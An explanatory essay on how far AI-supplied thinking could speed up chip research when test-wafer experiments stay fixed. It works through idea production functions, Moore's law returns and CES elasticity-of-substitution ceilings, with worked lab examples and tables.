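# Physical experiments as a limit on automated chip research: the elasticity of substitution between cognitive labour and fab experiments

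## Chip research and the question of automating it

Automated chip research is semiconductor research in which AI systems do the thinking that engineers and scientists do now, such as choosing designs, planning experiments and interpreting results. The rest of the work is physical and consists of running test wafers (thin silicon discs on which a factory prints many chips at once) through a fab, or chip factory, and measuring what comes out. AI could supply a thousand times more thinking without increasing the number of test wafers. Economists and AI forecasters have therefore asked how far thinking can make up for missing experiments. In their models, the answer depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments.

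### How AI chips improve

AI models run on chips specialised for multiplying large tables of numbers. Research in three layers of the industry increases how much computation these chips give for their price.

*Architecture and circuit design* is the work of Nvidia and its competitors. Their engineers decide how many arithmetic units a chip has and how data moves between those units and memory. They write the circuits in a kind of programming language, check them by simulation and lay out the transistors, the tiny switches that make up every circuit. They do most of this on computers. The first finished chips come late in the process and show whether the design reaches the speed and power consumption predicted by simulation. If a fault is serious enough, the fab has to make a corrected version.

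*Manufacturing process* research happens at companies such as TSMC in Taiwan, which makes chips to other firms' designs. Process engineers work out the hundreds of steps (such as depositing a film, printing a pattern and etching away part of the film) that turn a blank wafer into working chips. A small change in one step can disrupt another in ways that theory predicts poorly, so the engineers test a recipe on wafers, measure the result, adjust the recipe and repeat.

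*Equipment and materials* research supplies the machines and chemicals for those steps. ASML in the Netherlands builds the lithography machines that print circuit patterns with light, and other firms develop etching tools, gases and light-sensitive coatings. Much of the work is optics, mechanics and chemistry, but engineers can tell whether a machine or coating is good enough only by using it on wafers and checking how sharp the lines are and how many defects they have.

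A circuit designer can learn a great deal without a fab, and much more than a process engineer can. Nearly all the models simplify by treating chip research as a single activity.

### The chip technology feedback loop

Forecasters care about chip research because better chips run more copies of an AI model and let developers train more capable models, which can then do more chip research. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine that could design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, splits that idea into separate loops. In the software loop, AI writes better AI software. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more fabs and so more chips. In the *chip technology feedback loop*, which sits between these two,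 AI takes over the cognitive research at Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and similar companies, and the same number of factories produces better chips.

The three authors expect chip technology to be harder to automate than software. Much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside the companies, so there is little data to train AI on. The tasks also vary more, and the experiments take place in the physical world. The feedback loop is also slower. The authors roughly estimate that a fab can start printing a new design within weeks, but that printing as many chips as already exist would take about a year, and that new process technology needs many months to reach the factories.

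However, the loop could run a long way. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that chip technology could increase the computation available for AI about a million-fold before it meets physical limits. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a starting value of at least 10^17 computations per dollar and a maximum for the current hardware paradigm of between 10^21 and 10^25. Both estimates of the remaining gains are guesses about distant engineering.

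*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) treats the question more formally, modelling several research sectors that raise one another's productivity. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produced a singularity within six years, meaning growth that keeps speeding up until the model's quantities become infinite. Bottlenecks do not overturn this result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. Whether it would do so in chip research is very uncertain, because one of the tasks is running wafers.

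Automating research has become a practical question, at least for research that needs no fab. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). In the chip industry, the change has begun in design. Synopsys, which sells chip design software, introduced a platform of seven specialised AI agents the same month (Downing 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). Nvidia uses AI agents in its own chip engineering (Burt 2026, *Nvidia Accelerates Chip Engineering With AI Agents*).

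These systems are some way from replacing a design team. When Nvidia and the start-up ChipAgents released a deliberately difficult test of chip design, the best agent, which ran on Anthropic's Fable 5.1, scored 16.6%, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. Low scores on tests like this have tended to rise quickly.

Anthropic's own experience also gives an early hint of what happens when only one part of research speeds up. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in August 2026 that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into its products, and that research was moving significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would without AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reported that human review of code had become the new bottleneck.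 Better AI might remove that bottleneck by doing the reviewing as well, but it could not take over a wafer's time in the fab in the same way.

### The idea production function

Economists describe research with an *idea production function*, a formula for the speed of technical progress. Two things go into it: how much research effort people (or machines) are making, and how advanced the technology already is. For chips it reads

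dH/dt = H^(1−β) × F^λ

Here H is the computation that a dollar of chips buys, dH/dt is how fast H rises, and F is the *research input*, the combined amount of research effort, which equals 1 today. Most versions include a constant in front, which a suitable choice of units removes. The economist Charles Jones introduced the formula in 1995 for the productivity of whole economies, and researchers have since applied it to single technologies, as *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) explains in its survey of ways to estimate the formula.

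Dividing both sides by H gives the growth rate of chip performance per dollar, H^(−β) × F^λ, and makes the exponents easier to interpret.

The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as the technology advances. If β is 0.2, each doubling of H cuts the growth rate from the same effort by about 13%. If β is zero, ideas never get harder to find and constant effort gives exponential growth.

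The *parallelisation exponent* λ measures how much research speeds up when more effort is applied at the same time. Doubling the research input doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5, because teams duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results.

The ratio of the two is the *returns to research*, r = λ/β. Suppose research input and chip performance both grow at steady percentage rates. Then H^(−β) × F^λ must stay constant, so β times the growth rate of H equals λ times the growth rate of F. H therefore grows r times as fast as F, and performance per dollar doubles r times for each doubling of research input. Under steady growth, cumulative research input grows at the same rate as current input, so forecasters usually define r as the number of doublings of performance for each doubling of *cumulative* research input.

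The value r = 1 is a threshold for the feedback loop. Suppose better chips raised the whole research input in proportion, so that F = H. The growth rate of H would then be H^(λ−β), and each doubling of H would take less time than the one before if r is above 1 (that is, if λ is larger than β) and more time if r is below 1. This is a strong assumption, because better chips give AI more capacity to think, and thinking is only part of F.

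### Moore's law and the returns to chip research

The best-known measurement of r for chips comes from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated that keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Their 2017 working paper of the same title explains the calculation.

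"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research output by the growth in transistor counts, treating the doubling every two years as constant growth of 35% a year from 1971 to 2014. For research input, it adds up the research and development spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers from around the world, using patents to estimate how much conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung spent on semiconductors. It then divides each year's total by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. The result is the number of "effective researchers", meaning the graduates that the money could have hired.

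That number grew by 6.8% a year while transistor counts kept growing at the same rate. Dividing the first rate by the second gives β of about 0.2 and, since the paper sets λ to 1, r of about 5. Each doubling of research effort went with about five doublings of the transistor count. Semiconductors have the mildest diminishing returns of any field in the study. For the American economy as a whole, β is above 3.

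The result depends on whose spending is counted. The working paper gives several versions, and the last column here shows 35% divided by the growth of effort in each.

| R&D spending counted | Rise in research effort, 1971–2014 | Growth per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Narrow: each firm weighted by its share of semiconductor patents | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
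| Broad, with less weight on conglomerates and memory makers | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel only | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

The Intel row is the least reliable because Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971. Even so, r is well above 1 in every row.

Transistor counts differ from computation per dollar, the H of the formula, but the estimates of r can be similar. In their companion note *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill also put r for computation per dollar at about 5. *GATE* implies a lower r of about 1.8, since its central values for hardware are 0.14 for λ and 0.0769 for β.

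The λ of 0.14 deserves as much attention as the r, because automation would be a sudden change. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* makes the same point about AI software. With λ at 1, a sudden tenfold rise in research input makes chips improve ten times as fast, but with λ at 0.14 they improve only 38% faster. Bloom and colleagues' data can't show which value is nearer the truth, because steady growth rates determine only the ratio of λ to β. When they reran their numbers with λ at 0.75, β fell in proportion and r came out the same. Erdil and colleagues add that, in practice, the available measures of research input often explain fluctuations in progress no better than no measure at all.

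A more basic limitation is that the number of "effective researchers" is research spending divided by a wage, and that spending covers wafers, masks (the plates that carry the circuit pattern), machines and chemicals as well as engineers. If a graduate earns $100,000, a firm that spends $200 million in a year counts as 2,000 effective researchers whether it employs 2,000 people and never touches a wafer, or employs 800 people and spends the other $120 million on fab work. Bloom and colleagues knew this and had a good reason to divide by a wage, because it gives the right unit for testing whether constant research effort can sustain constant growth. But it means that an r of 5 is the return to a growing budget, which firms could divide between people and experiments as they saw fit. It doesn't show what would have happened if the number of engineers had grown 18-fold and the number of wafers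 had not.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill try to correct for this. They assume that cognitive labour makes up 60% of the inputs to hardware research, and so cut r from 5 to about 3. They then raise it to about 6, because better chips also allow more capable AI models, and lower it to about 4, because returns shrink over time. Since some experts think the current way of making chips is nearing fundamental limits, they lower it once more, without giving a number, and conclude only that r is probably still "comfortably above 1". Multiplying by 0.6 in the first step assumes that 1% more cognitive labour is always worth 0.6% more of every input, however much faster labour grows than experiments. This is reasonable for small changes, but for a thousandfold increase in cognitive labour with the same number of wafers, it amounts to assuming an elasticity of substitution of exactly one, which is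 the value in dispute.

F therefore has to be broken down into its inputs. *Cognitive labour* (L) is the thinking, whether people or AI systems do it, and *experiment input* (E) is the physical part: wafers, masks, machine hours, measurement and time in the fab. Research on AI software has the same structure, with computing power in place of wafers. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), for instance, F combines cognitive labour with the computing power used for experiments. AI could raise L enormously within a few years, while E grows only as fast as companies can build and equip fabs. How much faster would chips improve if cognitive labour became unlimited but experiments did not?

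## The elasticity of substitution between thinking and experimenting

How much automation speeds up chip research depends on how well extra thinking makes up for missing experiments. Engineers already trade one for the other. To develop a new etching recipe, they can spend a week simulating it before using any wafers, or skip the simulation and try twenty versions in the fab. The *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, measures how much a lab shifts between the two when their relative price changes.

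### Prices and the mix of inputs

If thinking becomes 1% cheaper relative to experiments, a lab that wants the most research for its money will use more thinking per experiment. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which thinking per experiment rises. *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020) defines σ this way for any pair of inputs.

Suppose a lab spends $300 million a year on 1,000 engineers and $200 million on test lots, running 100 lots a month. (A lot is a batch of wafers, usually 25, that travel through the fab together.) It has ten engineers for each monthly lot. If engineers become half as expensive and the price of lots stays the same, the lab stays at ten engineers per lot if σ is 0, and moves to about 14 if σ is 0.5, 20 if σ is 1, and 40 if σ is 2.

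Engineers took 60% of the lab's budget before the price fell. Their share drops to 51% with σ at 0.5, because the lower price outweighs the extra hiring. It stays at 60% with σ at 1 and rises to 75% with σ at 2. Economists call two inputs *complements* when σ is below one and *substitutes* when it is above one. Food and other goods are complements in this sense. Trammell and Korinek point out that people spent a larger share of their income on food when it was scarce.

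Computers may be another example. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) finds that the share of American business income paid to computers has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. An elasticity below one would produce that fall. But the share had risen from 3.7% in the late 1990s, when computers were also getting cheaper, so the pattern is only suggestive.

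### The CES formula

To see what σ means for the speed of research, economists need a formula for the research input F. The usual choice is the *CES function*, short for constant elasticity of substitution:

F = [αE^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Cognitive labour L and experiment input E both equal 1 today, so F does too. The *experiment weight* α is the share of research cost that goes to experiments at today's mix, and it is 0.4 for the imaginary lab. The exponent ρ is determined by σ and is negative when σ is below one.

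The lab gets the most from its budget when the last dollar spent on engineers adds as much to F as the last dollar spent on lots. Working that condition through the formula gives

L/E = [((1−α)/α) × (price of E / price of L)]^σ

so halving the price of thinking multiplies the ratio of thinking to experiments by 2^σ, as in the example. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use an equation of this kind to estimate σ for AI software research. After taking logarithms, σ is the slope of the line that relates the input ratio to the price ratio.

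Now give the lab ten times as much thinking and the same 100 lots a month.

If σ is 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, and F is the smaller of L and E. Each monthly lot keeps ten engineers busy, so 9,000 of the 10,000 engineers have nothing useful to do, and F stays at 1.

If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the formula becomes F = 1/(0.4/E + 0.6/L). The lab's research input, F, rises to 1/(0.4 + 0.06), or 2.17. More thinking shrinks the 0.06 but not the 0.4, so F can never exceed 1/0.4, or 2.5. F has such a limit whenever σ is below one.

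If σ is 1, then ρ is 0 and the formula is undefined, but as σ approaches 1 the formula approaches the *Cobb–Douglas* function, F = E^0.4 × L^0.6. Each tenfold increase in thinking then multiplies F by 10^0.6, or about 3.98, so F can grow without limit.

If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5 and F = (0.4√E + 0.6√L)² = 5.28. Even if the lab stopped running lots, so that E was zero, F would be 3.6 and research would go 3.6 times as fast as today. That might be believable for some kinds of circuit design, but hardly for etching.

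An input is *essential* if research stops without it. Thinking and experiments are both essential when σ is 1 or less, but an essential input need not limit the speed of progress. In the Cobb–Douglas case (σ = 1), the lab needs some wafers, but with enough thinking it could progress at any speed on a single lot a year.

These differences become large only when the mix of thinking and experiments changes a lot. If the lab has 10% more thinking, F rises by 5.8% with σ at 0.5 and by 5.9% with σ at 1 or 2. With a thousand times the thinking, F is 2.5 with σ at 0.5, 63 with σ at 1 and 375 with σ at 2. A lab manager who has seen only small changes in staffing would have almost no way to tell which value of σ applies to the lab.

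### Cost shares, returns to research and delays

A large budget share for experiments does not show that they are hard to replace, though people often assume it does. The share is α, which can vary independently of σ. For example, one lab might develop etching recipes, with σ at 0.5, while another adjusts the patterns on masks, where simulation predicts most results and σ is 2. Both spend 60% of their budget on thinking and 40% on experiments. If AI makes thinking ten times cheaper and their total budgets stay the same, the etching lab will spend 32% on thinking and the mask lab 94%.

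A cost share is sufficient evidence only if σ is already known to be 1. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) combines cognitive labour with physical labour and capital in a Cobb–Douglas function, and suggests using labour's share of income in the whole economy to estimate the exponent on thinking. This method is sensible if the function is Cobb–Douglas, but it can't test whether it is.

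σ governs how thinking and experiments combine to make F, while the returns to research, r, govern how much chips improve as F accumulates. Doubling both engineers and lots doubles F whatever σ is, but σ matters when the lab doubles only one of them. An industry that has always expanded both together could therefore have an r of 5 with almost any σ. The parallelisation exponent λ is also separate from σ, since it applies to F as a whole.

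A fixed delay is easy to mistake for a low σ. Suppose a lot takes 60 days to go through the fab, and engineers then need 30 days to interpret the results and design the next lot, making a *learning cycle* of 90 days. If AI made the thinking instantaneous, the cycle would still take 60 days, so the lab could run at most 1.5 times as many cycles a year. The CES formula gives exactly the same limit with σ at 0.5 and α at two thirds. But in that formula, ten times as many lots would speed up research a great deal. In the delay example, the extra lots let the lab try more recipes side by side, but the results still take 60 days.

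Tom Davidson makes this distinction about AI research in the comments on an online essay, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu's paper has a similar title). He notes that progress can stall even with plenty of experiments if they have to be run one after another. His toy formula for weekly progress is log(1000 + L^0.5 × E^0.5). The part with L and E is Cobb–Douglas, so σ is 1, but the logarithm flattens progress once the inputs are large enough. Davidson doubts that reality looks like this, because adding research effort would eventually become pointless, and he knows of no science where that has happened.

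### Research as many tasks

Davidson also observes that economists use the CES function largely because it is mathematically convenient. Modelling research as a set of separate tasks gives a better reason to use it for research. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat research as a large number of tasks, such as ordering supplies, analysing data and carrying out experiments, with people doing some and machines doing the others. The tasks combine with an elasticity below one, so the tasks that get done least hold back the whole. Aghion, Jones and Jones call this "weak link" production. If people spread themselves evenly over the human tasks and machines do the same over theirs, the formula reduces to a CES function with two inputs, people and machines.

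In their model, people are the scarce input. Machines accumulate as the economy grows, and the speed of research comes to depend on the number of researchers. Automated chip research reverses this, because thinking becomes abundant while fab work is scarce.

Suppose chip research consists of ten equally important tasks. Six are thinking, and only equipment can do the other four, such as depositing films, etching them, measuring the result and running chips hot for weeks to see whether they fail. If σ between the tasks is 0.5, F is ten divided by the sum of 1/x over all the tasks, where x is the amount of each task done relative to today. Every x starts at 1, so the sum is 10. If AI raises the six thinking tasks tenfold, the sum falls to 4.6 and F rises to 2.17. This is the same as in the lab above, because four fab tasks in ten make α 0.4. The fab tasks' share of the sum rises from 40% to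 87%, so almost any further gain has to come from them.

Thinking cannot deposit a film, so cognitive labour (L) never replaces experiments (E) within a task. Here σ describes substitution between tasks, meaning how far better recipes and better interpretation of the measurements make up for not having additional films, etches and tests.

A lab may also be able to move a task from one input to the other. Suppose a simulation becomes good enough to replace one of the four fab tasks. The same amount of thinking is then spread slightly more thinly over seven tasks, and the same fab capacity has to serve only three. F rises from 2.17 to 3.26 without any more wafers or thinking. Jones and Tonetti point out that the elasticity between two inputs is higher than the elasticity between the tasks, because firms can reassign tasks when prices change. An estimate of the elasticity between inputs is therefore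 an upper bound on the elasticity between tasks.

The elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments, σ, depends on how long a lab has to reorganise. Davidson cites Charles Jones's hypothesis that σ is low in the short run and rises to 1 in the long run, as people invent methods that make better use of whatever has become plentiful. Davidson thinks AI researchers working on software could reorganise in days or weeks. Chip engineers would probably need longer, since they would have to check each new simulation against real wafers before trusting it.

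In models of research, σ can refer to inputs other than thinking and experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) derives the same kind of two-input formula from tasks, but its inputs are human researchers and the computing power that runs AI researchers, both of which supply thinking. Tadepalli states that the model leaves out bottlenecks from experiments, so its σ can't be used to estimate how well thinking replaces fab experiments.

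### A million engineers, or every fab in the world

Extreme cases give a rough check on σ. Suppose the imaginary lab has a million engineers, a thousand times as many as before, and one lot a month instead of 100. It would do research ten times as fast as the ordinary lab if σ were 1, about 360 times as fast if σ were 2, and a fortieth as fast if σ were 0.5.

Few people would expect a million engineers with one lot to make faster progress than 1,000 engineers with 100 lots, even if the million gave each wafer a different recipe, measured every chip and spent the month discussing the results. That expectation implies a σ below about 0.87, given an experiment weight of 0.4. But at σ = 0.5, the million would progress at a fortieth of the speed with a hundredth of the lots, so they would learn only 2.5 times as much from each lot. A million people could plausibly do better than that, which would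 put σ above 0.5.

The opposite extreme is one engineer with every fab in the world, perhaps a million lots a month. With σ at 1, this engineer would achieve 63% of what the 1,000-person lab does, which seems far too much for someone who could look at only a tiny part of the results. With σ at 0.5, the engineer would achieve one six-hundredth of what the lab does, or 1.7 times what one engineer contributes there. That seems too little, because the engineer could have the fabs try recipes at random and keep the best, much as evolution designs organisms without thinking. So this case also suggests a σ between 0.5 and 1, though these judgments are guesses.

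A commenter on Davidson's essay used a similar case to attack the whole approach. In the example, a single slow researcher, Bob, does all AI research with today's computing power. Bob's contemporaries could put a low σ into the formula and conclude that billions of brilliant colleagues would speed up progress only about fourfold, although real AI companies are far more than four times as fast as Bob. Davidson replies that the calculation assumes neither input is already badly scarce. In Bob's world, another researcher would speed up progress greatly and another computer hardly at all, so the weight on experiments would be close to zero. The weight of 0.4 applies to the lab's current mix of researchers and computing power, and using it for a different mix gives meaningless results.

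The commenter's other example is less extreme and harder to dismiss. If a company's researchers thought ten times more slowly, and the best of them were only as good as a typical employee today, the company might well be ten times slower. Making researchers faster and better than today's ought then to help about as much, since it would be a strange coincidence if the gains ran out at exactly today's human level. With σ at 0.5, however, the formula implies that cutting the chip lab's thinking to a tenth makes it 6.4 times slower, while ten times the thinking makes it only 2.17 times faster.

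Davidson considers this probably the strongest argument against a low σ. But the way labs spend money explains the coincidence. They choose how many engineers to hire and how many lots to run, and they stop hiring engineers when another lot would be a better use of the money. A lab that spends well will therefore usually be near the point where adding more of only one input starts to help much less.

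All of these cases assume that σ is the same at every mix, and it may not be. *Isoelastic Elasticity of Substitution Production Functions* (Growiec and Muck, 2019) derives functions in which σ changes with the ratio of the inputs or their cost shares. Chip research could easily behave like this. Today's engineers might save many wafers by planning their lots better, so that σ is close to 1 for modest changes in the mix. Once they had planned every lot as well as anyone could, more thinking would add very little, and σ would fall towards zero. The million engineers may be a good guide to that second situation but a poor one to what the next few thousand engineers could do.

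## How an elasticity below one caps the speedup

A *ceiling* is the largest multiple of today's research input that unlimited thinking can reach with a fixed supply of experiments. For the imaginary lab, with σ at 0.5, the ceiling is 2.5. It depends on σ and on the experiment weight α, and it rises very steeply as σ approaches one.

### Deriving the ceiling

Start from the CES function and hold the experiment input at today's level, so that E = 1. Since 1 raised to any power is still 1, the formula becomes

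F = [α + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

When σ is below one, ρ is negative, so L^ρ gets smaller as L gets larger. With σ at 0.7, for example, ρ is about −0.43. L^ρ is 1 today, 0.37 when the lab has ten times as much thinking, and 0.05 when it has a thousand times as much. As L grows without limit, the term containing L disappears and only α is left inside the brackets:

ceiling = α^(1/ρ) = (1/α)^(σ/(1−σ))

The second form follows from ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. With α at 0.4 and σ at 0.7, the ceiling is 2.5 to the power 2.33, or about 8.5. An unlimited supply of perfect engineers would raise the lab's research input about 8.5-fold if the lab kept running 100 lots a month.

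| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.3 | 3.3 | 17 | 123 | 51,000 |
| α = 0.4 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 39 | 3,800 |
| α = 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 16 | 512 |

The exponent σ/(1−σ) explains the pattern. It is 1 when σ is 0.5, 4 when σ is 0.8 and 9 when σ is 0.9, and it goes to infinity as σ approaches one. Small errors in σ can therefore change the ceiling enormously. If σ were estimated at 0.85 ± 0.05, the ceiling at α = 0.4 could be anything from 39 to 3,800. The experiment weight α matters too, especially when σ is high. Lowering α from 0.5 to 0.3 raises the ceiling by two thirds when σ is 0.5, but about a hundredfold when σ is 0.9.

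The ceiling is also proportional to E, because the CES function has constant returns to scale (doubling both inputs doubles F). With σ at 0.7, a lab that ran 200 lots a month instead of 100 would have a ceiling of 17.

### Using the ceiling to guess σ

Few engineers have an opinion about the elasticity of substitution (σ), but they may have one about the maximum speedup, which can be used to estimate σ. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson applies this approach to AI software. He asks how much faster algorithms would improve if trillions of superintelligent researchers joined the AI companies tomorrow but had to share today's computers. They could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and come up with far better ideas. Davidson finds a maximum speedup below 10x implausible, and one below 30x somewhat implausible. Since he gives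 thinking and computing equal weight, a maximum of 10x corresponds to a σ of 0.77 and a maximum of 30x to about 0.83. He concludes that σ in AI software research most likely lies between 0.83 and 1.

Chip engineers could answer the same question about test lots. With α at 0.4, an engineer who thinks that unlimited brilliant colleagues would raise research input tenfold implies a σ of about 0.72. A hundredfold increase, the figure in Davidson's earlier forecasting model, the Full Takeoff Model, implies about 0.83, and a thousandfold increase implies about 0.88. Such answers are guesses about a situation that nobody has seen, but they still narrow σ down, because a tenfold difference between answers changes σ by only about 0.1 or less. For the same reason, a small error in a measured σ becomes a large error in the ceiling.

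The formula treats the two inputs alike, so it also limits the gain from extra experiments. With unlimited lots and today's 1,000 engineers, F approaches (1−α)^(1/ρ), which is 3.3 when σ is 0.7. A commenter on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* thinks this symmetry counts against a low σ. The commenter imagines an AI company with its present staff but no computers, only a man with an abacus. Under the formula with a low σ, modern chips would make that staff only about four times as fast, which the commenter considers absurd.

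Davidson's reply to the commenter's similar story about Bob, the lone researcher, also applies to the abacus company. The weights in the formula describe one particular mix of inputs, and the company's mix is very different. But the commenter also makes a historical argument that this reply doesn't answer. Computing power for AI experiments has grown by around eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in 13 years, while the number of people working at the frontier has grown by three or four. If σ were low, extra researchers would have been almost useless at the beginning of that period, when computing power was scarce, and the commenter doubts that they were. This is decent evidence against a low σ in AI software research. Learning the same thing about chips would require a period in which the number of engineers per lot changed by a factor of thousands.

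### How quickly the ceiling comes near

The ceiling matters only if a lab gets close to it. The next table shows F for several increases in thinking, with α at 0.4 and the number of lots unchanged.

| σ | 10 times the thinking | 100 times | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 7.1 | 8.4 | 8.5 |
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 8.3 | 15 | 32 | 39 |
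| 0.9 | 3.7 | 12 | 33 | 307 | 3,800 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 16 | 63 | 4,000 | none |

With σ at 0.7, ten times the thinking gets the lab more than a third of the way to its ceiling, 31 times gets it halfway, and a thousand times gets it most of the way. With σ at 0.9, the ceiling of 3,800 is almost irrelevant, because a thousand times the thinking raises F to only 33 and reaching half the ceiling would take about 280 billion times today's thinking.

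A very high ceiling therefore doesn't promise a large gain. If σ is 0.9, chip research will run into some other obstacle long before F nears its ceiling, so the useful figure is F at the amount of thinking AI actually provides. At a thousand times the thinking, lowering σ from 1 to 0.9 makes the ceiling finite but only halves F, while lowering it to 0.7 cuts F to about a ninth of its value at σ = 1.

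We could learn little about σ from even a tenfold rise in thinking, because F would be between 3.0 and 4.0 for any σ from 0.7 to 1. F differs clearly across these values of σ only after thinking has grown a hundredfold or more.

Davidson makes a similar point about AI software, using σ between 0.83 and 1. He concludes that the exact value within this range makes no big difference until cognitive labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude, so a shortage of computing power would not hold back the early stages of a software explosion. With his equal weights, however, a thousandfold increase in cognitive labour gives F of about 10 with σ at 0.83 and 32 with σ at 1. The two curves look close together on a graph that covers many orders of magnitude, but a threefold difference would matter a great deal to anyone planning around it.

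### From research input to better chips

F measures research effort. The speed of progress depends on F^λ, where λ is the parallelisation exponent. The level of chip technology then depends on how long the faster progress lasts and how quickly ideas get harder to find.

With a ceiling of 8.5, unlimited thinking makes chips improve 8.5 times as fast if λ is 1, 2.9 times as fast if λ is 0.5, and only 1.35 times as fast if λ is 0.14, *GATE*'s central value for hardware. This also complicates Davidson's way of guessing σ, because an engineer who says that chips would improve a hundred times as fast is describing F^λ, and with λ at 0.5 that speedup takes a research input of 10,000.

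Even F^λ may overstate the speedup, because it assumes that doubling research input always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however large the input already is. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this can't be right. In his example, no number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it, and they need several rounds of this before the factory gets much better. Adding engineers can't remove those rounds, although a good enough simulator of the production line might let them run some of the tests at the same time.

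Trammell adds what he calls parallelisation technology, meaning the tools and methods that let people or machines divide up research and combine the results. In his model, effective research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the raw inputs or the capacity to use them in parallel. If this capacity grows as fast as the inputs, the usual forecasts still hold. If it grows more slowly than the inputs but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens, but later. If it grows just fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

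This limit, like a fixed delay in the fab, would apply even if σ were 1 and wafers were plentiful. Nobody knows how tight it is. Trammell proposes measuring it by giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time. That would be much easier to do for software than for etching recipes.

The last step goes from speed to level. Suppose thinking became unlimited overnight and F jumped to its ceiling of 8.5 and stayed there. Chips improve by 35% a year today, as in Moore's law, λ is 1 and β is 0.2. The growth rate of chip performance per dollar is then

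0.35 × 8.5 × H^(−0.2)

and the solution, starting from H = 1, is

H = (1 + 0.2 × 0.35 × 8.5 × t)^5

where t is the time in years. The growth rate starts at 8.5 times today's and falls as H rises. After one year, chips are about ten times better per dollar, and progress is already down to 5.3 times today's pace. After five years they are about a thousand times better, and progress is 2.1 times as fast as today. It takes 12.6 years for the growth rate to fall all the way back to 35%. By then chips have improved 44,000-fold, which would take about thirty years at the historical rate.

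Technology can keep improving even when research input is capped, so chip research with a σ of 0.7 could still bring enormous changes. The calculation above gives a thousandfold improvement in five years, compared with less than sixfold at Moore's law rates. That result is optimistic, since new process technology takes many months to reach factories and the million-fold room for improvement may be an overestimate. It also depends heavily on λ. With *GATE*'s values of 0.14 for λ and 0.0769 for β, the same jump in research input makes chips only nine times better after five years, compared with five times better with no extra research input. For estimating how much unlimited cognitive labour would improve chips over the next few years, λ matters at least as much as σ.

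### When progress stops accelerating

The effect of an overnight jump in cognitive labour is simple to calculate, but the calculation leaves out the feedback loop in which better chips provide more cognitive labour. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, credits the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec with writing equations in the 1980s and 1990s in which AI labour speeds up Moore's law. Suppose that cognitive labour rises in step with chip performance, so that L = H, while E stays at 1. Progress accelerates if each chip improvement makes the next one come sooner.

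The growth rate of H is H^(−β) × F^λ, and a 1% rise in H affects both factors. The first falls by β%, because ideas have become harder to find. The second rises because L has also grown by 1%. How much F responds depends on the *share* of L in research input, which is

s = (1−α)L^ρ / [α + (1−α)L^ρ]

A 1% rise in L raises F by s%, and therefore raises F^λ by λ × s%. Progress speeds up if this gain is larger than the loss, so if λ × s is larger than β. Dividing by β gives the condition

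s × r > 1

where r is λ/β, the returns to research.

At today's mix, s is 1−α, or 0.6. With r at 5, the product of the two is 3, and because this is above 1, the feedback loop accelerates. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill make the same adjustment when they cut r from 5 to 3 to allow for experiments. If σ is 1, s stays at 0.6 and their correction is enough. If σ is below 1, s falls as cognitive labour becomes more plentiful, and eventually the product drops below 1.

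With r at 5, acceleration stops when s reaches one fifth. The L term in the denominator of s, 0.6 × L^ρ, must then equal a quarter of α, or 0.1. L^ρ is therefore one sixth, so L is 6^(7/3), or about 65, when σ is 0.7. F is then 0.5^(−7/3), or about 5, well below its ceiling of 8.5.

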